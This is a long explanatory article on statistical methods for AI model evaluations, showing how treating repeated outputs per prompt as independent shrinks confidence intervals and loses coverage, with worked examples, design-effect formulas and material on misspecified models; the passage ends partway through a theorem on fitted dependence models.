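# Confidence intervals for correlated model outputs: how assuming independence loses coverage, and what to do instead

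## What does a 95% confidence interval promise, and where does independence enter?

A confidence interval is a range reported around an estimate to show how far chance may have moved it. In tests of AI language models, the estimate is often a failure rate. Testers give the model a set of prompts and calculate the share of outputs that fail some check, such as whether an answer is correct or code runs. The textbook formula for the interval treats every output as an independent draw, like separate tosses of one coin. But outputs that share a prompt, a source text or a model often fail together, and the interval can then be much too narrow.

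Suppose a tester takes 100 prompts, collects 10 outputs on each, and finds 200 failures among the 1,000 outputs. The estimated failure rate, p̂, is 20%. With other prompts and outputs, the same test might have given 18% or 23%. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over imagined repetitions of the whole study. For outcomes of 0 or 1, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide for people who evaluate language models, gives the usual standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of p̂. Here n is the number of independently drawn questions. If the tester uses the 1,000 outputs as n instead, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000) ≈ 0.0126, and the resulting interval, called the naive interval, runs from 17.5% to 22.5%.

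The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the interval. Once the data are collected, the range from 17.5% to 22.5% either contains the true rate or it doesn't. The tester hopes for 95% coverage, which means that if many people repeated the study with fresh data and computed intervals the same way, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

That sentence doesn't define "the true rate" or "repeated the study." The tester must name a target rate, which is the quantity the interval should contain, and the population of prompts and outputs it refers to. Repeating the study could mean redrawing the outputs for the same prompts, or redrawing both. Much of the confusion about correlated outputs comes from leaving this unspecified.

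### The step that uses independence

Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the outputs, with X = 1 for a failure and X = 0 otherwise, and p for the target rate. A single output has variance p(1 − p). The estimate is the average of the X's, and the variance of an average is always

Var(p̂) = (1/n²) × [sum of the n variances + sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of different outputs].

The variances sum to np(1 − p). If the outputs are independent, every covariance is zero, so the second sum disappears and p(1 − p)/n remains. This is the only step that uses independence. The example has 1,000 variances but 100 × 10 × 9 = 9,000 ordered pairs of outputs that share a prompt, so even a small covariance per pair adds up.

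A group of outputs that share something, here a prompt, is a cluster. The correlation between two outputs of the same cluster is the intraclass correlation, ρ. If outputs on different prompts are uncorrelated and each prompt has m outputs, the formula becomes

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect. The total of 200 failures in 1,000 outputs carries no information about ρ. To learn anything about it the tester has to keep the failures prompt by prompt.

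### A failure rate for each prompt

The ten outputs for a prompt are correlated because some prompts are harder than others, even though the model generates each output separately with new random numbers. Let Θ be the latent failure rate, the chance that an output fails on a particular prompt. Given the prompt, the ten outputs are independent, and each fails with probability Θ. But Θ varies across prompts. If the first output on a randomly drawn prompt fails, the prompt is probably one of the harder ones, so the next output fails with probability greater than p.

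The size of the correlation follows in two lines. Two outputs on a random prompt both fail with probability E[Θ²], where E denotes the average over prompts. If they were independent the probability would be p². The difference, E[Θ²] − p², is the variance of Θ, and it is also the covariance of the two outputs. Dividing by the variance of a single output gives

ρ = Var(Θ)/(p(1 − p)).

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-assisted security checks, gives the same identity for success rates. It also warns that a shared prompt does not make separately sampled outputs dependent once the prompt is fixed, so dependence given the prompt differs from dependence across a population of prompts.

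Three quite different populations of prompts could have produced the 200 failures. For each population, the table gives the half-width of a correct 95% interval for two possible targets. The naive half-width is 2.5 points in every row.

| Population of prompts | ρ | Target: prompts like these | Target: these 100 prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 20% of the time | 0 | ± 2.5 points | ± 2.5 points |
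| Half never fail, half fail 40% of the time | 0.25 | ± 4.5 points | ± 2.1 points |
| One in five always fails, the rest never | 1 | ± 7.8 points | 0 |

In the bottom row, the ten outputs on each prompt give no more information than one would, so the study effectively has 100 data points. The middle row is closer to what we would expect from a real test, and the rest of the example uses it.

A random seed is the number that starts the model's random choice of words. Using a fresh seed for every output makes the outputs independent given the prompt, but outputs from the same prompt still share the same Θ, so they remain correlated. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, resamples whole clusters when the data include repeated answers to one question.

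Miller splits the variance in a way that shows how much extra seeds can buy. One part comes from the choice of questions and the other from the randomness of the answers to a given question, and repeated answers shrink only the latter. In the middle row of the table this gives

Var(p̂) = (0.04 + 0.12/m)/100,

where 0.04 is Var(Θ) and 0.12 is the average of Θ(1 − Θ). With unlimited outputs per prompt the 0.12 vanishes and the half-width settles at 3.9 points. The naive interval, at ten outputs per prompt, is already narrower than that. At 1,000 outputs per prompt the naive half-width would be a quarter of a point, with the same 100 prompts behind it.

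Turning the randomness off does not help either. The sampling temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and at zero the model in effect gives its likeliest answer every time. Miller works through a true/false test in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each rate rounds to 0 or 1, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and ρ rises from 1/3 to 1.

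### Which prompts is the rate about?

The intervals in the last column of the table get narrower as ρ rises because their target is the model's failure rate on these 100 prompts and no others. A tester might want that rate if the prompts are the complete list of requests that a product will send. A repetition of the study then redraws the outputs but keeps the prompts, so each Θ is a constant, the outputs are independent given the prompts, and all the covariances are zero. The correct variance is the average of Θ(1 − Θ) divided by 1,000, which never exceeds p(1 − p)/1,000. At worst, pooling the outputs makes the interval for this target somewhat too wide.

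Most readers of a failure rate want to know the rate on prompts like these, rather than only on these exact prompts. Repeating the study then means drawing new prompts too, so Θ varies from study to study. The pooled formula omits that variation.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. They call performance on the included questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, shows both for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The simple method there divides the standard deviation of the results across questions by the square root of the number of questions. It gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for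 benchmark accuracy, since the spread between questions is irrelevant to someone who cares only about those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider universe of similar questions.

So a positive ρ alone does not determine whether to correct for it. Economists had the same debate about clustered standard errors, which allow observations within a group to be correlated. A common practice was to compute the standard error with and without clustering, and to cluster if the answer changed. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) reject that test in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They argue that the need to cluster depends on how the units were sampled and, in an experiment, on how treatment was assigned. If someone estimates a population mean from a simple random sample of individuals, clustering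 is unnecessary, however strongly people from the same region resemble each other, and it makes the interval too wide, possibly by a lot.

An earlier draft of the same paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), simulates a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. A treatment has an effect of +1 in half of the clusters and −1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. The simulation draws a random 1% of the units 10,000 times. The ordinary standard error was about 0.007, and its intervals covered the true average 95.0% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals covered the true average 100% of the time. If the 100 clusters had instead been sampled from a population of 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been right and the ordinary one wrong. The sample can't show which of these situations produced it, so the 2022 version states that information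 about the need to adjust for clustered sampling has to come from outside the sample.

The same rule applies to model outputs. A tester who estimates the failure rate over a log of a million exchanges from 1,000 picked at random need not cluster by topic or language, even if failures are concentrated in some topics. The test with 100 prompts is different because each prompt brings ten outputs into the sample together. If the target includes prompts outside the 100, the interval has to account for this grouping. The rule also applies to how treatments are assigned. A tester who compares two system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and uses the same one for all ten outputs on a question has assigned the treatment by cluster, and should cluster by question.

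Miller's framework assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population, which he acknowledges is hypothetical. Someone who writes 100 prompts has not drawn them from any population. The wider interval therefore has its stated coverage only to the extent that writing prompts resembles drawing them at random, and no formula can check that. It is probably still the better interval to report, since readers will generalise from the number whether or not the tester invites them to.

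### Prompts, models and time

A shared prompt is the easiest source of dependence to see, but outputs can also be dependent when their prompts have something in common, such as a passage of text or a template. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) has the same structure as the running example on a smaller scale, with five attempts at each of fifteen tasks. It resamples whole tasks to get its intervals and reports that intervals computed over attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower. Taken at face value, that corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.3. The paper interprets its intervals as describing this task set, but by the argument above, resampling tasks measures uncertainty about other tasks, and a narrower interval would be enough for these fifteen alone. The effect can be larger when questions share a passage. In Miller's figures for DROP, a reading test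 with several questions on each passage, the clustered standard error is about three times the naive one.

A shared model is harder to notice, because most tests use the same model for every output. All 1,000 outputs in the example come from one model, so the 20% describes that model. As evidence about language models in general, the outputs form a single cluster, however many prompts are added. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, considers the case where the models are the sample, and argues that a ranking of models must treat each model as a cluster. It adds that panels of 11 to 20 models are so small that a nominal 5% significance test gives a false positive 8% to 12% of the time.

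The coin picture does not cover dependence that comes from the order of attempts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* restricts its model to repetitions of a fixed procedure and excludes those in which each attempt changes the information or method for the next. The model therefore does not apply to an agent that reads the log of its failed attempt before trying again, or to a tester who rewords the prompt after every failure. In these cases the prompt has no single Θ, and the correlation between attempts 1 and 2 need not equal the correlation between attempts 1 and 10, so a formula with a single ρ no longer describes the data.

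### Wrong width and wrong value

When someone wrongly assumes independence, the interval can fail in two ways, and the remedies have little in common.

One possible error is an interval that is centered on the right value but has the wrong width. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this error on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems in which many problems share a template. Each simulated evaluation used 100 problems, and Qiu varied only the number of templates they came from, with 1,000 random draws for each number.

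| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 |

The average width of the interval stayed between 13.4 and 13.8 points throughout, while the scatter of the score more than tripled. The scores themselves were nearly unbiased, within 0.7 points of the target in every setting, so the intervals had the right centre and missed because they were too short. (The 0.99 in the top row is above 95% because the draws took a large share of a finite pool of 250 templates without replacement. That steadies the score, and the naive formula ignores it.)

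The other failure is an interval around the wrong value. Suppose someone plans to give the model a second try and wants to know how often two outputs on the same prompt both fail. For the 1,000 outputs in the running example, multiplying the separate failure rates gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the population where half of the prompts never fail and half fail 40% of the time, the true rate is half of 0.4², or 8%. Squaring the ends of the naive interval gives a range from 3.1% to 5.1%, and correcting the width for the shared prompts stretches it to between 2.4% and 6.0%. Neither range includes the true rate. Multiplying the rates is a case of misspecification, and the resulting gap between 4% and 8% is exactly Var(Θ), the same quantity that made the interval for the single rate too narrow. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns against multiplying the error rates of two automatic checkers that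 share failure modes. More data make the problem worse because the range narrows around the wrong value. With 10,000 prompts instead of 100, the corrected range would typically run from 3.8% to 4.2%.

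## How much coverage is lost when repeated outputs are counted as independent?

The loss of coverage depends only on the design effect from the previous section, D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If a tester collects m outputs on each of k prompts, the total is n = km. Each output is correlated with the m − 1 others on its prompt, and this multiplies the variance of p̂ by D compared with n independent outputs. The effective sample size, n/D, is the number of independent outputs that would estimate the mean equally precisely. In the running example, ρ = 0.25 and D = 3.25, so the 1,000 outputs have an effective sample size of about 308.

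### From the design effect to coverage

Since the true standard error is √D times the naive one, the naive interval reaches only 1.96/√D true standard errors from its centre. With many prompts, p̂ is approximately normally distributed around p, and the interval contains p with probability

coverage = 2Φ(1.96/√D) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The last column of the table shows how many outputs per prompt produce each design effect when ρ is only 0.1.

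| D | Naive interval too narrow by a factor of | Coverage | Outputs per prompt at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 89% | 6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 83% | 11 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 74% | 21 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 62% | 41 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 46% | 91 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 34% | 191 |

Even a weak correlation can therefore greatly reduce coverage if each prompt has many outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. At ρ = 0.1, clusters of 25 give D = 3.4, and the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. With ρ = 0.258 and 20 answers per prompt, D was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. A naive interval for the overall rate would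 have had about 58% coverage.

In the running example, D = 3.25 gives a coverage of 72%, with the misses split about equally between the two sides. If a model's true failure rate is exactly at an acceptance limit, the upper end of the naive interval falls below that limit 14% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. A naive 99% interval on the same data still has only 85% coverage.

The formula for D assumes equally many outputs on every prompt. If prompt i has mᵢ outputs, counting the pairs that share a prompt gives

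D = 1 + (Σmᵢ²/n − 1)ρ.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, recommends the average cluster size as a reasonable approximation when sizes differ. This works for moderate differences, but it understates the loss of coverage when a few prompts dominate the log. For example, if 90 prompts have one output each and 10 prompts have 91 each, the average is ten outputs per prompt. At ρ = 0.3, using that average gives a design effect of 3.7 and coverage of 69%, but the actual design effect is 25.6 and coverage is around 30%.

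### More outputs per prompt, or more prompts?

Whether collecting more data makes the naive interval more trustworthy depends on which kind of data the tester adds. The next table is for a true failure rate of 20% and ρ = 0.3, with half-widths in percentage points.

| Prompts × outputs per prompt | Effective sample size | Naive half-width | Correct half-width | Coverage of the naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
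| 100 × 1 | 100 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 95% |
| 100 × 10 | 270 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 69% |
| 100 × 100 | 326 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 28% |
| 100 × 1,000 | 333 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 2,703 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 69% |
| 10,000 × 10 | 27,027 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 69% |

Both patterns follow from Miller's split of the variance, written in terms of ρ:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/k × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

If the k prompts stay fixed while m grows, the term (1 − ρ)/m vanishes and the variance approaches ρp(1 − p)/k, which equals Var(Θ)/k. The true standard error therefore can't fall below √(ρp(1 − p)/k) without more prompts, and the effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, here 333. The naive variance, p(1 − p)/(km), still shrinks to zero. D therefore grows without bound, so 1.96/√D goes to zero and the coverage goes to 2Φ(0) − 1 = 0. For large m, the coverage is roughly 1.56/√(ρm), so quadrupling the outputs per prompt roughly halves it.

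The limit is easy to picture without the formula. With endless outputs, p̂ settles on the average latent failure rate of the 100 chosen prompts. That average differs from p by the luck of the draw, and the naive interval closes in on it. (The average can hit p exactly if Θ takes only a few values. In the running example this happens when exactly 50 of the 100 prompts are of the hard kind, which has a probability of 8%. Coverage then levels off near 8% rather than at zero.)

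Increasing the number of prompts k while keeping m fixed does not restore the lost coverage. D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ does not depend on k, so it stays at 3.7. The true and naive standard errors both shrink in proportion to 1/√k, so their ratio stays at √3.7 ≈ 1.9. The estimate is an average of k independent prompt averages, so the normal approximation improves as k grows, and the coverage converges to 2Φ(1.96/1.92) − 1 ≈ 69%. The estimate converges to the true rate, but the interval is 1.9 times too narrow at every sample size. Miller therefore calls a standard error pooled over all answers inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data do not correct it.

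The floor also matters when the budget is fixed. The last row of the table and the row for 100 × 1,000 both use 100,000 outputs, but one is equivalent to 81 times as many independent outputs as the other. Anglin gives an example with a smaller difference. With 400 texts to label and ρ = 0.1, a properly adjusted interval is ±4.3 points if each author contributed 10 texts and ±9.3 points if each contributed 50. For the mathematics test from the previous section, where problems share templates, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. At that value, going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

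The effective sample size for a single prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this limit to language models that grade the same answer repeatedly. On one test set, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings for every model tested.

The effective sample size measures how precisely the data estimate a mean, and using it for other calculations can be misleading. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the example of the chance of solving a task at least once, which depends on more than a mean and a correlation. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on average and ρ = 0.1. Unlimited attempts at one task then have an effective sample size of 10, and 10 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of at least one success. But the actual limit is 100% if every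 task has some chance of success, however small, and 53% if 47% of tasks are never solved and the others are solved on 19% of attempts. Both cases are compatible with the same mean and ρ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that even substituting n/D for n in a binomial formula is only a first-order heuristic.

### The coverage formula against simulations

The classic demonstration comes from economics. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) examined a popular way to estimate a law's effect, which compares the change in an outcome in the states that passed the law with the change in other states. They used survey data on the wages of about 540,000 women in 50 US states over 21 years. They picked a year and 25 states at random, pretended that those states had passed a law that year, and estimated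 its effect on wages with the conventional standard error. They repeated this with at least 200 sets of imaginary laws. Since the laws had no effect, a 95% interval should have excluded zero about 5% of the time, but it did so 67.5% of the time.

Women in the same state and year share economic conditions, which explains part of the excess. But when the researchers allowed for any correlation within a state and year, the false positive rate fell only to 44%. Most of the remaining excess came from correlation between years. Unusually high wages in a state tend to persist, and an imaginary law, once passed, stays in force. When the researchers switched the laws on in ten randomly chosen years and off in the others, the false positive rate dropped to 5%. Someone testing a language model can make the same mistake by clustering at too low a level, for example by question when several questions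 share a passage.

Bertrand and colleagues also varied the size of the data set. The states correspond to prompts here, and the years to outputs per prompt.

| States × years | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 50 × 21 | 49% |
| 20 × 21 | 39% |
| 10 × 21 | 44% |
| 6 × 21 | 38% |
| 50 × 11 | 20% |
| 50 × 5 | 8% |
| 50 × 2 | 5.5% |

The baseline is 49% because these runs also drew the states at random, with replacement. Adding states did not lower the false positive rate, and adding years raised it, as expected from the two limits. By the coverage formula, a 49% false positive rate corresponds to a design effect of about 8. The error was also common in published work. Bertrand and colleagues found 92 papers that used the method in six journals between 1990 and 2000. Of these, 65 were exposed to the problem and five tried to correct for it.

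Anglin's simulations are closer to tests of AI models. They concern a program that classifies several texts by each person and is more accurate on some people's writing than on others'. Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The probability of correct classification varied by person, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so ρ was about 0.11. Anglin then drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with 1,000 samples at each size.

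With about 30 texts per person, intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true value only about 65% of the time. These were Agresti–Coull intervals, which behave better than the textbook interval when the rate is near 0 or 1, so the textbook formula's known weakness at high rates had little to do with the low coverage. The coverage formula gives 66%, with D ≈ 4.2. With about three texts per person, Anglin's plain bootstrap, which resamples individual texts and recomputes the estimate each time, had about 92% coverage, and the formula also gives 92%. The formula assumes many clusters, so such close agreement in samples with as few as five people is probably partly luck.

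The formula fits real model outputs slightly less well. With Qiu's ρ of 0.74, it gives coverage of 86%, 68% and 52% for 2, 5 and 10 problems per template, whereas Qiu measured 92%, 69% and 51%. The gap at two problems per template probably comes from the finite pool of templates and a fixed mix of difficulty levels.

Qiu ran the same kind of test on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, using the published results of 129 AI systems. Tasks from one repository resemble each other only weakly (ρ is typically about 0.04), but when all 40 tasks in a test came from a single repository, the naive interval's coverage fell from 95% to 83%.

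Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with clustered questions, varying the strength of the clustering between data sets. Their settings imply strong clustering, with an average ρ of about 0.6. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one that modelled the clusters reached its stated coverage at every sample size. The standard correction for clusters fell short in small samples, which a later section on corrected intervals covers.

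### Outputs in a sequence

Outputs can also depend on their neighbours in time, for instance when one user sends a series of related requests. The same variance argument applies, but the covariances now depend on how far apart two outputs are. If outputs h steps apart have correlation r_h, the design effect for a series of n outputs is

D = 1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/n)r₁ + (1 − 2/n)r₂ + … + (1/n)r₍ₙ₋₁₎].

If the correlation shrinks by the same factor r with every step, so that r_h is r to the power h, then D approaches (1 + r)/(1 − r) as the series gets longer. For r = 0.5, this limit is D = 3, which gives coverage of 74% however long the series gets. Outputs far apart are nearly independent, so lengthening the series adds information much as extra prompts would. If the correlation instead levels off above zero, for example because the whole series comes from one prompt, D grows in proportion to n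 and coverage falls towards zero.

Bertrand and colleagues simulated 21 years of wage data with this pattern of decay. With r at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, imaginary laws appeared significant in 12%, 19%, 33% and 37% of the runs. The formula for a long series gives 11%, 20%, 33% and 51%. The last figure is probably too high because 21 years, split into periods before and after the law, are too few for a correlation of 0.8 to decay close to zero. With r = −0.4, the false positives fell to 0.8% because negative correlation makes the naive interval too wide.

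### When is the loss negligible?

Near D = 1, coverage falls by a little over one percentage point for every 0.1 added to D. The loss stays below one point if (m − 1)ρ is less than about 0.09, and below five points if it is less than about 0.42. With ten outputs per prompt, ρ has to be below 0.01 to keep the loss under one point and below 0.05 to keep it under five. With two outputs per prompt, the loss is still under five points when ρ is 0.4.

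A tester can rarely confirm that ρ is below 0.01. With 100 prompts and ten outputs on each, an estimate of ρ has a standard error of about 0.015 even when the true value is zero. So ρ could be 0.03 even when a test finds no significant correlation, and coverage would then be 92%. That may be acceptable, but it doesn't justify collecting far more outputs per prompt and still using the naive interval, because at 1,000 outputs per prompt, a ρ of just 0.01 lowers coverage to 45%.

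Even a large ρ may not reduce coverage if the sampling did not select whole clusters. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts directly from the whole simulated population, without first choosing people, the unadjusted intervals had about 95% coverage at every level of correlation tested. This agrees with Abadie and colleagues' rule that simple random sampling requires no adjustment for clustering.

The loss also disappears when the sample includes nearly every cluster. On SWE-bench, only ten repositories have at least five tasks. When Qiu drew eight of them and took five tasks from each, the textbook design effect implied a standard deviation 7% larger than for 40 tasks drawn at random. The actual standard deviation was 4% smaller, because the set of repositories could vary little from one draw to the next.

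Fixing the mix of clusters in advance has a similar effect. Qiu sorted the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each simulated test used all the problems from 12 randomly chosen groups, the naive interval's coverage was 58%. When every test had the same mix of groups, coverage was 99%, even though the problems within a group resembled each other just as much.

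Comparisons between two models on the same prompts need the most care, since multiplying by the design effect can make them worse. A prompt that is hard for both models raises both failure rates, and the shared difficulty cancels when one subtracts the rates. If each model gives m outputs on each of k prompts, the variance of the difference between their failure rates is

[Var(Θ_A − Θ_B) + (w_A + w_B)/m]/k,

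where w is the average of Θ(1 − Θ) for each model. Suppose a second model takes the running example's test, and the same prompts are hard for it to the same degree. The first term is then zero, and a correct interval for the difference extends 3.0 points to each side. The naive interval, which treats all 2,000 outputs as independent, extends 3.5 points and is slightly too wide. Applying the design effect of 3.25 to each model's variance would stretch it to 6.3 points, more than twice the correct width.

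For this reason, *Who Gets Named* applies the design effect to comparisons between groups of prompts but compares models within each prompt. Miller likewise recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question. The gain depends on whether the same questions are hard for both models. If a question's difficulty for one model is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, Var(Θ_A − Θ_B) is the sum of the two separate variances, and the naive interval for the difference undercovers as badly as the one for a single model.

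## Why can a fitted estimate miss the true rate more often as data grow?

The naive interval in the previous section was too short, but its centre approached the true rate as the tester added prompts. An estimate from a wrong model of the data approaches a different value, and an interval that shrinks around that value will eventually exclude the true rate.

### Two checkers with overlapping errors

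Suppose two automatic checkers look for faults in a model's outputs, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. A tester measures the two miss rates on separate samples of n faulty outputs each, then multiplies them to estimate how often a fault gets past both. The errors of the two checkers have a correlation of 0.1, so the true joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 1.9%,

where 0.1 × 0.9 is the variance of a single miss, coded as 0 or 1. The independence product approaches 1.0%. The distance between the value a fitted model approaches with unlimited data and the true rate is the misspecification gap, Δ, which here is 0.9 percentage points.

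If small errors a and b affect the two measured rates, their product is off by about 0.1a + 0.1b. Each error has variance 0.09/n, so the variance of the product is about 2 × 0.01 × 0.09/n = 0.0018/n. Its standard error is σ/√n, with σ = √0.0018 ≈ 0.042. By the normal approximation, an interval of 1.96 standard errors (SE) to each side of the product contains the true joint rate with probability

coverage = Φ(1.96 − Δ/SE) − Φ(−1.96 − Δ/SE).

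| Faulty outputs per checker | Half-width | Gap | Coverage of the true joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.18 points | 0.9 points | 68% |
| 100 | 0.83 points | 0.9 points | 44% |
| 200 | 0.59 points | 0.9 points | 15% |
| 400 | 0.42 points | 0.9 points | 1% |

The table assumes the standard error is known. A tester has to estimate it from the same data, and a product that happens to come out high gets a wider interval. With that included, coverage is still low, at about 42% for 100 outputs and 5% for 400.

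Coverage drops to one half when the half-width equals the gap. Setting 1.96σ/√n = Δ and solving for n gives

n\* = (1.96σ/Δ)²,

or about 85 outputs per checker in this example. For two checkers with the same miss rate p and error correlation r, the formula becomes n\* ≈ 7.7p/(r²(1 − p)). At p = 10%, a correlation of 0.03 would halve the coverage at about 950 outputs per checker, and a correlation of 0.01 at about 8,500. So a tester with small samples can often multiply rates without noticing any harm, because the interval is wide enough to hide the gap. A larger study of the same design removes that protection.

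As n grows, the product scatters less, and its typical distance from 1.9% falls until it settles at 0.9 points. The estimate from 400 outputs is therefore still better than the one from 50. But the interval covers the true rate less often, because it accounts only for the part of the error that shrinks.

### What does a wrong model converge to?

Multiplying two rates is a simple case of fitting a model. The usual general method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, examined what this method estimates when no parameter values make the model true.

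The lecture notes Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short derivation. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f(x|θ) the model's distribution with parameter θ. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that maximises the average of log f(Xᵢ|θ) over the sample. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches its expected value under g, which equals

E[log g(X)] − E[log(g(X)/f(X|θ))].

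The first term does not depend on θ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model to the truth, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. In the limit, maximising the likelihood is therefore equivalent to minimising this divergence. If a single θ\* minimises it, and some technical conditions hold, the estimate converges to θ\*.

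As data grow, the fit converges to the member of the model family closest to the truth in the Kullback–Leibler sense. White warns that this limit may or may not give the right value for a particular quantity. Suppose the tester runs both checkers on the same outputs and fits a model in which their misses are independent. The likelihood splits into one factor for each checker, so the best fit puts each miss rate at 10%, whatever the correlation. Those rates are right, but the model multiplies them to get a joint miss rate of 1.0%, which is wrong. No other independent model is closer to the truth, but Kullback–Leibler closeness is an average over all the data, and a rare joint event contributes little to it.

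### Robust standard errors correct the width

Statisticians have a standard remedy for doubtful models, which is to replace the usual standard error with a robust one. The usual formula relies on the model twice, once to find the estimate and again to work out how much the estimate varies. The robust version, often called the sandwich estimator, takes the variation from the data instead. Write z for the derivative of log f(X|θ) with respect to θ, and z′ for the derivative of z. The variance of the estimate in a large sample is then approximately

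Var(z)/(n × E[z′]²),

with both parts evaluated at θ\* under the true distribution. If the model is correct, Var(z) equals −E[z′] and the expression simplifies to the textbook formula. If it is wrong, the two parts generally differ, and the robust formula estimates each of them from the sample.

The robust standard error correctly describes the scatter of the estimate around θ\*, but it cannot change θ\* itself. Stanford works out the formula for an exponential model of waiting times. In a made-up case, the true waiting times are spread evenly between 0 and 2 minutes. The fitted exponential has the right mean of 1 minute, but it implies that 13.5% of waits last longer than 2 minutes, when none do. The textbook standard error of the fitted rate is 1/√n, while the robust one is 0.58/√n because these waits vary less than exponential ones would. Using the robust standard error therefore narrows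 the interval around 13.5%, so it excludes the true value of zero at a smaller sample size.

For the checkers tested on the same outputs, the correction widens the interval, but not by enough. Their errors are positively correlated, so the two measured rates tend to be too high or too low together, and the standard error of the product rises by a factor of √1.1, or about 5%. At 400 outputs, coverage rises from about 1% to about 2%. In the running example, allowing for the shared prompts likewise widened the range for two failures on one prompt, but the range still excluded the true rate.

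*Misspecification in Econometrics* (Armstrong, 2025), a review of how statisticians deal with wrong models, calls the limit of such a fit a pseudo-parameter. An interval with robust standard errors is valid for the pseudo-parameter, which may have no clear relation to the quantity the researcher wanted. Armstrong illustrates this with a design in which everyone above a cutoff on some score receives a treatment, and a jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures its effect. In the simulated data, the true curve bends smoothly through the cutoff, so the effect is zero. Straight lines fitted on each side do not meet at the cutoff, and the gap between them, though it has a sensible description, is not the effect of the treatment. Read as the effect, it gives an estimate of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096, and the 95% interval, from about 0.20 to 0.58, excludes the true value of zero.

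Comparing the two kinds of standard error can at least warn of misspecification. *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* proposes a formal test based on the difference between them, and argues that a misspecified model biases the estimates of all but a few quantities, whether or not the robust version is used. Such a test can only find a misfit that shows up in the data. When the two checkers see separate samples, the misses within each sample are independent, so the two standard errors agree and the test finds nothing.

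### A theorem about fitted dependence models

A tester who doubts that the components are independent might fit a model that allows dependence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that this can fail in the same way. It considers systems built from several AI agents (language models that carry out tasks), where the tester wants to know the probability that every agent succeeds on the same task. The tester estimates the dependence from the success rates of single agents and pairs, calculates the all-success probability from the fitted model, and uses the bootstrap to put a lower confidence bound on it.

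Let R\* be the true all-success probability, and let R be the value the fitted model gives when the single and pairwise rates are known exactly. Assume the model overestimates R\*, so Δ = R − R\* is positive. The lower bound is R − Gₙ, where the margin Gₙ includes both the sampling error and the bootstrap's allowance for it. The only other assumption is that Gₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, meaning that √n × Gₙ stays within some fixed range with probability as close to 1 as one likes. By Theorem 4.2 of the paper, the probability that the lower bound is at or below R\* then goes to zero as n grows.

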